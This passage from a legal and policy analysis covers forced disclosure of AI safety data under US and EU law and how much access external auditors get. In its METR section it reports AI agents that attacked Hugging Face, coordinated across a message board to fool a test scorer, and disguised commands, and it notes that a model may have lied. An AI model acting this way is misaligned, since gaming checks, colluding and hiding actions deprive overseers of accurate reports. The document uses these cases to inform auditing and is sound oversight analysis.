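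Reports disagree about whether the companies stopped. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) said the statement appeared to confirm that their tests were continuing. According to Faisal's *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026), Reuters reported a day later that all three companies had paused, with Anthropic holding back since October and Google since November. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had complied. The Reuters account is the most specific, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the statement, because a company could stop searching for new weaknesses and still check what each new model can do.

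Nobody has pointed to a law that would have made the companies comply. The NSA has tried both orders and requests on cryptographers before. In 1978 it had secrecy orders placed on two inventors' patent applications for encryption devices, then backed down after public protests. A few years later researchers agreed to a voluntary system for sending the agency their papers before publication. Patent secrecy orders still exist, but they apply only to patent applications, and a company that keeps a discovery to itself has no reason to file one.

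A company will find it harder to refuse a voluntary request from an agency that also reviews its models. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. If that is accurate, a developer that ignored the request could reasonably worry about its next release.

The NSA is considering firmer rules, according to the Reuters report that Faisal describes. People doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry would need security clearances, the agency would see significant findings first, and commercial users would face limits on using AI to find weaknesses in encryption. It isn't clear whether these rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Clearances would greatly affect anyone who wanted to speak, because holders sign a lifelong secrecy agreement with the government and can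 go to prison for revealing classified information. Whistleblower laws generally don't protect someone who gives classified material to a journalist.

Secrecy at the US government's request could also conflict with a developer's duties in Europe. Model reports required under the EU's Code of Practice may omit only information protected by national security laws, so an informal request from the NSA would not justify an omission. If OpenAI or Anthropic released one of these models in the EU, it might have to tell the AI Office about the cryptographic tests unless the US government had already classified the results.

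The companies' decision to withhold their methods is easy to defend, because attackers could use those methods before banks and hospitals had replaced their software. Users mainly needed to know that some older systems were at risk and what to replace them with, and by 2 December they had been told both. The delay is harder to judge. VandeHei says the matter had been discussed privately since the summer, but only the companies and the government know what they had found by then.

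## Constitutional objections in the United States: property, speech and self-incrimination

A company can argue that the Constitution forbids the demand itself, instead of relying on secrecy after disclosure. It can claim that the demand takes its property, forces it to speak or makes it incriminate itself. *Morton Salt* showed that the Fourth Amendment rarely stops a reasonable demand for business records, so companies have looked for better arguments in other parts of the Constitution.

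### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Courts find a taking almost automatically when the government physically seizes property or removes all the economic value of a piece of land. In most other cases they weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing, and whether it is more like a seizure or an ordinary regulation.

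In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto said it had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to register its pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to release some of this data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each piece of data, which depended on the wording of the pesticide law at the time.

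| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | Nothing about disclosure | No |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | The agency could not disclose data that the company had marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After the 1978 amendments | The agency could disclose health, safety and environmental data, even if it was a trade secret | No |

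Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act to protect data it submitted before 1972, but the Court did not consider the Act's penalties for leaks a promise of secrecy, especially in an industry that had long worried the public. After 1978 Monsanto knew that the agency might publish its data and submitted it anyway, in exchange for permission to sell its products. The government had made and then broken a promise of secrecy only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978. The Court did not strike down the law even for that data, because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation.

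In a footnote in *Monsanto*, the Court explained that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors. If publication reveals a pesticide's harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the company has lost sales but the government has not taken a trade secret. By the same reasoning, a developer could not demand compensation for customers who left after learning that its model's safeguards failed a third of the time.

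Other parts of a safety file have a better claim to protection. Test questions and attack prompts are expensive to write and lose much of their value once other developers can train on them. Full transcripts may be even more sensitive. Musser (2026) points out in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that outsiders can use a model's inputs and outputs to train a much cheaper imitation. Developers also rely heavily on trade secret law because patents and copyright cover little of what makes a model good, and publishing a trade secret permanently ends its protection.

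*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the case that should most worry a state. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, which the state could publish if doing so could reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court ruled for the companies, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret formula destroys all of its value and is therefore automatically a taking. The other found a taking under the *Penn Central* factors. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

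Massachusetts had argued that the companies accepted its terms by choosing to sell cigarettes there, much as Monsanto had accepted the terms of registration. The lead opinion rejected the comparison because permission to keep selling a lawful product is not a special favour from the state.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, took nearly the opposite view in August 2025. An Oregon law requires drugmakers to report the reasons for large price increases. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. Companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by the end of 2023, and Oregon had never published one. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Judge Koh (2025) compared the law with the pesticide rules after 1978. Drugmakers knew that Oregon might publish their secrets,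 and a company that valued its secrets more than the Oregon market could choose not to sell there.

The drugmakers' trade association had challenged the whole law in advance, so it had to show that every possible publication would be a taking, which is very hard. A company objecting to the release of one formula might still win. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argues that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would let a state take secrets from any industry merely by regulating it. It notes that cigarettes were heavily regulated too, and the tobacco companies won. This is a fair criticism of part of the opinion, but the Ninth Circuit also relied on Oregon's long-standing rule that the public interest can override trade secrecy.

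A state runs much less legal risk by requiring disclosure to a regulator than by requiring publication. A trade secret survives as long as the people who receive it must keep it confidential, so a developer that gives its attack prompts to an attorney general can still use them and keep them from competitors. For published documents, the redaction clauses in SB 53 and RAISE reduce the risk. A regulator could still expose the state to a legal claim by reusing what it receives. For example, if a state promised to keep a developer's hacking tests secret and then used them to help approve a competitor's model, the developer could make much the same complaint as Monsanto.

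Promises of secrecy make companies more willing to share, but a government that breaks them can owe compensation. A court might treat the public records exemption for California's incident reports like the promise Congress made in 1972. If the state later decided to publish old reports, it might have to pay for any trade secrets in them. It could avoid most of this risk by applying the new rule only to future reports. Musser recommends that legislators state from the start when officials may publish what they receive, and that they create a procedure for companies to claim compensation. The pesticide law sent some disputes over the value of data to arbitration. Such a procedure gives a court less reason to strike down the whole statute, as judges did in the Massachusetts case. Some scholars argue, however, that a state may not require a company to give up its secrets to get a licence, even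 if it announces the condition in advance.

### When disclosure is compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. How strictly a court examines a disclosure law depends mainly on what the law makes the company say.

Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Laws about commercial speech, such as advertising, face intermediate scrutiny, an easier test from *Central Hudson* (1980). The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

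The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe him no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so. Under this test, a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Ingredient lists and nutrition labels normally pass it.

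The Supreme Court limited the *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice, though accurate, concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. It found that the requirement probably failed even intermediate scrutiny. It said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

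In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another of Musk's companies, which runs the social network X, challenged a California law. The law required large social networks to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the reports would make a company reveal its opinions on politically charged subjects, in categories chosen by the state. It accepted that a network's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, so a law requiring their publication would be easier to defend.

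Keeping a report confidential helps less against a compelled-speech objection than against a takings claim. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), California wanted online businesses to assess the risk of their services exposing children to harmful material and to give the assessments to the state on request. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny even though the assessments would have stayed out of public view. In *Stolfi*, Koh explained that both decisions depended on the subjective and political nature of what the companies had to say. Her opinion suggests that courts should not presume that every report to a government agency is compelled speech, since ordinary government depends on reports such as tax returns and chemical reports. The panel did not need to settle that point. It treated Oregon's price reports as commercial speech because they gave buyers information about products on sale,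 and held that the reporting requirement survived intermediate scrutiny.

Suppose a state required developers to publish the share of hacking tasks that each new model completed in a standard test. The score would be a fact about a product, much like a car's fuel consumption, and *Zauderer* would probably apply. The developer's best argument would be that the score is misleading. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most of the agencies that had studied the chemical did not think it caused cancer. A state would therefore be wise to require only the score and the test conditions, without a label such as "dangerous".

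A score for a model that the company never releases is harder to classify. It gives customers no information about a product they can buy, so it may not be commercial speech. Under the approach Koh preferred, that classification would hardly matter, because a bare number is not a political opinion. If a court instead presumed that compelled reports need strict scrutiny, the state would have to defend its rule under the hardest test, even though regulators may need these scores most.

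An incident report consists mostly of dates, systems and events. In a 2005 case about drug-benefit managers, two federal appeals judges listed accident reports by transport companies and reports of environmental spills among thousands of routine duties that need no extensive First Amendment analysis. SB 53 also makes a developer explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. That takes judgment in applying a legal definition to facts, as when a factory decides whether a spill is large enough to report.

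Of the three, an opinion about catastrophic risk is the most open to a First Amendment challenge. A developer that regards talk of catastrophe as science fiction could argue that requiring it to publish summaries of its risk assessments under SB 53 forces it into a political argument on the state's terms, as in *X Corp.* SB 53 also resembles the law in *NetChoice*, which could hurt the state's defense, since both require a company to assess the harm its product might do.

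California has good answers to a First Amendment challenge to SB 53. The assessment in *NetChoice* concerned harm from material that children might read or watch, so it pushed companies to censor lawful speech. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is closer to an engineering question. SB 53 also lets a developer write its own safety framework and reach its own conclusions, including that the risk is negligible. Even under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, although the state would have to explain why a confidential report would not be enough. A requirement to report what tests a developer ran, the results and how the developer responded would be easier to defend than a rule copied from the European Code of Practice, which asks companies to explain why they consider the risks acceptable.

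The state can also lower the risk by publishing the information itself. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money went to charity. It suggested that the state could instead collect and publish the figures, without forcing fundraisers to deliver the message themselves. This would work well for test scores, but publishing attack prompts would solve the speech problem and create a property problem.

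Speech arguments are weakest against a subpoena for existing logs, because the developer does not have to write anything new. They are slightly stronger against a demand for a written explanation, but courts routinely require companies to answer questions about facts.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first significant test of these arguments for AI developers concerns training data. California's AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them, and how and why the developer cleaned or modified them. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 but also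 covers systems released since January 2022. It sets no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on 29 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. It made three claims:

- Its choice of datasets is a trade secret, so forced publication takes its property without compensation.
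- The law compels it to speak, and does so partly because supporters of the law were worried about bias in AI systems.
- Terms such as "high-level summary" and "data point" are so vague that a company cannot tell what it must disclose, which violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

In January xAI asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March. PPC Land reported that he agreed xAI had standing to sue, since California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found that xAI was not likely enough to win on any of its claims.

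On property, Bernal accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he faulted xAI for describing the AI industry in general terms instead of showing what was distinctive about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which weakened xAI's position. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that those summaries are quite general, especially OpenAI's. If California accepts them, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would give away anything valuable. xAI has a better argument against the law's retroactive reach, because a company that chose its data in 2022 could not have known California would later ask about it.

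On speech, Bernal followed *Stolfi* and treated the summaries as commercial speech, since they help customers choose between models. He thought they might well be factual and uncontroversial, but chose intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. Although California won, Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", and that later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands more than necessary. He rejected the vagueness claim mainly because the statute lists what a summary must contain and xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the order.

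xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In May it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as quoted by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It argues that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a sale, and that *Zauderer* covers only the correction of misleading advertisements. A brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit group, replies that the Ninth Circuit and several other appeals courts have already rejected the narrow reading of *Zauderer*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supports California on the speech claim.

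At the hearing before Bernal, xAI's lawyers likened training data to a product's ingredients. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology pointed out that this comparison is awkward for the company. It supports the property claim, because tobacco companies won in *Reilly* over disclosure of their ingredients, but it weakens the speech claim, because ingredient lists are among the most familiar disclosures that courts allow.

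The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Bernal's order is therefore still the only ruling on xAI's claims, and it decided only whether to suspend the law for now.

A law requiring safety test results would differ from AB 2013 in several ways, most of which favour the state. Protecting people from a dangerous product is a more important purpose than helping them compare datasets. Courts have accepted health and safety disclosures for more than a century, and in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court allowed the publication of safety data when the law had given companies fair warning. Test results also reveal less about how to build a competing model than training data does. SB 53 has a redaction clause, which AB 2013 lacks, and most of SB 53's duties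 apply to conduct after it took effect. xAI's safety framework is dated 30 December 2025, the day after the company sued over AB 2013, so it was apparently willing to publish at least some safety information.

Requiring developers to disclose safety data is harder to defend than requiring them to list datasets, because a risk assessment contains far more opinions than such a list. SB 53 also reaches models that developers keep for themselves, whereas AB 2013 covers only systems that people can use.

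The Supreme Court may change the rules for both laws. The drugmakers' association, PhRMA, asked it to review *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. PhRMA (2026) asked whether intermediate scrutiny is enough for laws that correct "information asymmetries" about products, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can never reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets. xAI filed its brief in support in March. On 22 June the Court asked for the federal government's opinion before deciding whether to take the case. Morgan (2026) reports in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that the Court does this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term. The government does not appear to have answered yet.

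If the Court took the case and limited commercial speech to advertising, SB 53's public reports could face strict scrutiny. Sokhansanj notes that the same reasoning would threaten many disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law. That is probably the best reason to expect a narrower ruling, such as one that protects a company's explanations of its decisions but not facts about its products. A developer would then still have to publish its test scores but might be able to withhold its reasoning about them.

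### Self-incrimination

Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody can also be compelled to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. Companies have not been able to use this privilege since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that a state may inspect how the corporations it charters use their powers. EU law gives companies more protection here by letting them decline to admit an infringement.

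In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a company officer cannot refuse to produce the company's records on the ground that doing so would incriminate him personally. A grand jury had ordered Randy Braswell, the president of two companies he controlled, to produce their records. He argued that handing them over would incriminate him by confirming that the records existed, that he had them and that they were genuine. The Court reasoned that an officer holds a company's records on its behalf, so producing them is the company's act, and the company has no privilege against self-incrimination. Prosecutors may not tell the jury that the officer personally produced the documents, but jurors may conclude from his position that he knew what was in them. The Court left open whether the rule applies to a company with a single employee, where the jury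 would know who had produced the records anyway.

Under *Braswell*, a frontier developer's head of safety cannot refuse to produce a transcript on the ground that it would show she ignored a warning. The rule also covers emails and work notes, if they are company records. The government can usually use what someone wrote voluntarily in a private diary, but the writer may be able to refuse to hand it over if doing so would itself reveal something incriminating. Appeals courts disagree about whether former employees who still have company documents can claim the privilege. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has let them do so because they no longer act for the company.

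Officers keep their right to refuse to give incriminating testimony. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), a union official failed to produce the union's books, and a court held him in contempt for refusing to say where they were. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that he had to hand over any books he held but did not have to answer questions that might incriminate him. The Anthropic executives whose testimony the FTC demanded have the same right.

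Employees could invoke the privilege against self-incrimination only if an answer might realistically help to convict them of a crime. Embarrassment is not enough, nor is the prospect of a civil penalty for the company. A manager who ran a test badly would have trouble meeting this standard, because most computer-crime offences require intent, but someone who had deleted logs after learning of an investigation could meet it easily. Prosecutors can overcome a refusal by granting immunity, which stops them from using the testimony, or evidence derived from it, against the witness. In a civil case, the judge or jury may hold the silence against the witness.

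In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court said that a corporation cannot use its officers' silence to avoid answering written questions and must appoint someone who can answer them without self-incrimination. A developer must therefore explain what its test logs show even if the engineer who ran the test refuses to talk.

The required-records doctrine limits even individuals' protection against self-incrimination. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit wholesaler had to produce the sales records that wartime price controls required him to keep, even though prosecutors used them against him. The Court later set three conditions in *Grosso v. United States* (1968): the government's purpose must be mainly regulatory, the records must be of a kind that the business normally keeps, and they must have "public aspects", which usually means that a valid regulation requires them.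 The doctrine did not apply in *Grosso* itself, because the government was demanding tax information from illegal gamblers, a group whose activities were already mostly criminal.

A law requiring developers to keep test logs would probably meet all three conditions of the required-records doctrine. Developers already keep such logs for their own reasons, and testing a model is lawful. But frontier developers are companies, so under *Braswell* they already cannot withhold their records by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination. The doctrine would matter more for a self-employed evaluator who tested models under contract and had not formed a company. If the law required evaluators to keep records of dangerous incidents, the evaluator would probably have to produce them, even if they revealed a crime, but could still refuse to answer incriminating questions about them.

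## What external auditors can obtain, and what developers may withhold from them

External auditors often understand test data better than judges or attorneys general do, but private auditors normally cannot subpoena it. They see only what the developer has agreed by contract to show them, unless a law requires the developer to show more or a public authority appoints them and demands access on their behalf. The European Commission, for example, can appoint experts to evaluate a model, but most people who test frontier models have access only by contract.

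### What METR could see at OpenAI

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the terms of these contracts are rarely public, and developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. But METR, the evaluation organisation, set out the terms of its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

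Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with the company on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

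The agreement excluded several questions that a regulator would want answered. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. They also did not examine how training produced the behaviour, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

Within those limits, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

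The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not query the main model in the attack. OpenAI describes this model as a research prototype that it never intended to release, and told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public from METR's published report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Other auditors should include a similar statement so that readers know whether the auditor considers the redacted material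 important.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest but would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

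### What the law adds

In the week before its agreement with OpenAI, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder. No American law requires developers to do this. The European Code of Practice comes closer, but it covers model evaluations rather than incident investigations.

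Companies that sign the Code must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their most advanced models for systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access that evaluators should get, where adequate for the task:

- the model's chains of thought;
- its logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next piece of text;
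- its activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes a question;
- its gradients, which show how its output would change if its weights changed slightly;
- the version with the fewest safety measures, which shows what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

A developer can avoid the external evaluation if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that has already complied with the Code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Relying on these scores is risky when the benchmarks don't measure a particular danger. For example, a model could match its predecessor on every hacking test and still be much more willing to leave its test environment.

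The AI Office also hasn't settled who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop planned for July to help develop the requirements. Until these are settled, a developer has considerable freedom to choose an evaluator it likes, or to say that it couldn't find one.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers have an incentive to sign the Code because regulators will assume that a company that follows it complies with the AI Act. An evaluator that gets too little access can't enforce the Code itself, but it can complain to the AI Office, which can use its own powers to press the company.

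The Digital Services Act gives auditors stronger rights, though for a different purpose. Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. They must give the auditor "access to all relevant data and premises" and answer its questions, and they must not hamper or unduly influence the audit. Under a rule like this, OpenAI could not have limited METR to seven questions if others were relevant to compliance.

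Under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the platform still chooses and contracts with its auditor, which gives an auditor that wants to keep its client a reason to be lenient. But the platform must publish the results and can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, according to Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but must send the full report to the Commission. Article 37 would cover an AI service only if the Commission classed it as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, the auditor would be checking the service's compliance with platform rules, and could probably not demand records of a hacking test on an unreleased model.

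Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's final law requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it gives evaluators no right to data. A developer could therefore report that outsiders played a small part, or none, and comply with both laws.

#### The comparison with financial audits

The accountants who audit listed companies also lack subpoena power, but they rarely need it. American listed companies must file audited accounts. If an auditor can't get enough evidence, it can refuse to give a clean opinion, which would alarm investors and could put the company in breach of its filing duties. An AI developer in a dispute with its evaluator can usually still release the model.

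It is also illegal to deceive a company's financial auditor. The SEC's Rule 13b2-2 forbids directors and officers to make materially false or misleading statements to the auditor, or to omit material facts the auditor needs to avoid being misled. They and anyone acting under their direction also may not coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor if they knew, or should have known, that this could make the accounts materially misleading. An executive who deliberately withholds some invoices can therefore break the law even if the others are genuine.

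No equivalent rule protects AI evaluators in the United States. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may well cover lying to an evaluator. It is less likely to cover failing to mention test runs the evaluator didn't know to ask for. Anthropic, which filed in October to sell shares to the public, will have to be honest with its accountants. But a failed safety test will matter to them only if it affects the accounts, for instance by making a large legal payout probable.

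### What developers withhold

| Material | Developer's usual reason | Law that could override a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief or competitor could run the model | Article 92 of the AI Act, but only for the Commission and the experts it appoints |
| Reasoning traces | Competitors could train cheaper imitations on them | A subpoena or discovery; the AI Act's duties, which signatories meet by giving evaluators access under the Code |
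| Unfavourable runs | The test was broken, or the run was a duplicate or irrelevant | A subpoena or discovery; laws against misleading statements, if the omission misleads |
| Unreleased models | They may be dangerous or commercially secret, and are not yet products | The AI Act before a planned release; its reach over models that stay internal is in dispute |
| User data | Privacy law and promises to users | A court order with safeguards; the Digital Services Act, for platforms it covers |

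Developers have a strong case for withholding a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can use the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards, and an evaluator's computers may be less secure than the developer's. Evaluators seldom need their own copy because they can do most of their work on the developer's machines.

Developers have a commercial reason to protect reasoning traces, but it justifies limiting publication much more than limiting auditors' access. OpenAI made this distinction when it let METR's team read all the reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts and publish 30 passages from it. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary API access can expose some of a model's training data. But every customer of a model already on sale has that access, so the developer gives up little by granting it to an auditor.

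Auditors need user data mainly for questions about a product in use, such as how often a chatbot encourages self-harm. They could often study these questions with a de-identified sample, like the one OpenAI had to produce in the copyright cases.

The reasons for leaving out unfavourable runs are the hardest for an auditor to check. Some tests are faulty, and a developer would be right to exclude them from a score. But according to METR, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat in OpenAI's hacking test had usually received tasks that were impossible by mistake. If OpenAI had discarded every run with a broken task, it would have lost much of the best evidence about how its models behave when they can't succeed honestly. An auditor should therefore see the excluded runs and the reason for each exclusion.

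### Who chooses the runs

Suppose a model fails in 5% of its test runs, and the developer has 10,000 runs on file. An auditor who picks 20 at random has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no failures. She might then easily conclude that the model is safer than it is, but she can calculate how far to trust the result. At the usual 95% confidence level, 20 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 14%. She would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

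If the developer picks the 20 runs, it can leave out every run that failed. It has 9,500 clean runs and could hand over all of them without revealing the problem. Reading more transcripts that the developer selected would only confirm to the auditor that the model can succeed.

The Code of Practice entitles the AI Office to random samples, but the minimum of five per evaluation is too few to estimate a model's failure rate well. If a model fails 5% of the time, five samples would include no failures about 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but a private evaluator can do so only if its contract allows it.

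Random selection also fails if the list of runs is incomplete. If a developer left the 500 failures off the list, no sample the auditor drew from it would include them. A developer can also omit runs by mistake. Anthropic's first search of its own test records in July missed an incident that its staff found weeks later.

An auditor can reduce this risk if the developer records each run as it starts and regularly gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of the list. A hash is a short code computed from the list, and changing any entry would almost certainly change the code. The developer can keep the list secret until the audit, but it can't delete a bad run afterwards without the auditor finding out. The hash doesn't reveal runs the developer never listed, so the auditor should also compare the list with records made for another purpose, such as bills for computing time.

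METR's team carried out a similar check. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection may well have made the agents look worse, because it favoured those that had attacked something. After the team noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI added a much larger one containing every run in the test that mentioned the message board's address. The team could test how complete their transcripts were because the agents' messages appeared both on the board and in the transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the run that had written each. The results suggested that the agents in the team's transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

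The records can also be false. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one command as another. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, as well as the transcripts, an auditor should ask for logs from systems the agents could not alter.

Random samples are likely to miss rare events. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 runs. If each had been confined to a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including at least one. To look for such incidents, an auditor has to search all the records with her own search terms. She also needs a random sample of the unflagged runs to find out what the search missed.

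### How much access is enough

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines the company's risks as a whole. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

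METR's work at OpenAI doesn't fully match any one level. Its team read raw transcripts and interviewed staff, which is more than many evaluators get to do. But it had agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or its response, both of which an organisation-wide audit would cover.

The scale would stop companies from presenting a week of API testing as a full audit, but it would not make them accept a deeper one. The paper expresses hope that insurers and government buyers will demand audits, and it proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate models and would benefit from this demand. To address the conflict of interest when a company pays its own auditor, the paper would require disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditor and company.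 It also proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse when the system changes enough to undermine them.

Goyal and colleagues ask the narrower question of how much access an auditor needs for a given task, and whether more data or computing power can make up for having less access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied how much of the model's internals each probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. The results let them draw curves joining the combinations that performed equally well. Where such a curve slopes, the auditor can trade one resource for another.

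The answer depended on the task:

- **Measuring unfairness.** The probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, across 1,650 small models. More queries and a larger probe helped more than seeing inside the model.
- **Catching a dishonest developer.** The probe had to tell whether the developer had reported a model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different one. Seeing inside the model was decisive.
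- **Detecting lies.** The probe judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. Access to one hidden layer, a stage of the model's internal processing, made most of the difference. For kinds of lies that the probe had not met in training, deeper access did not always help, but a larger probe did.

An auditor who can't see inside a model could therefore ask for more queries if she is measuring unfairness. If she suspects that the developer is manipulating the answers, more queries would be a poor substitute for seeing inside the model. However, two of the study's three tasks used small models built for the purpose, and a better probe might do more with the same access. The experiments also did not test the value of logs and internal documents, which METR's team depended on.

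The paper cites an earlier exercise that supports giving auditors deeper access for a harder task, in this case finding a model's hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team limited to an API did not.

#### Testing without exposing secrets

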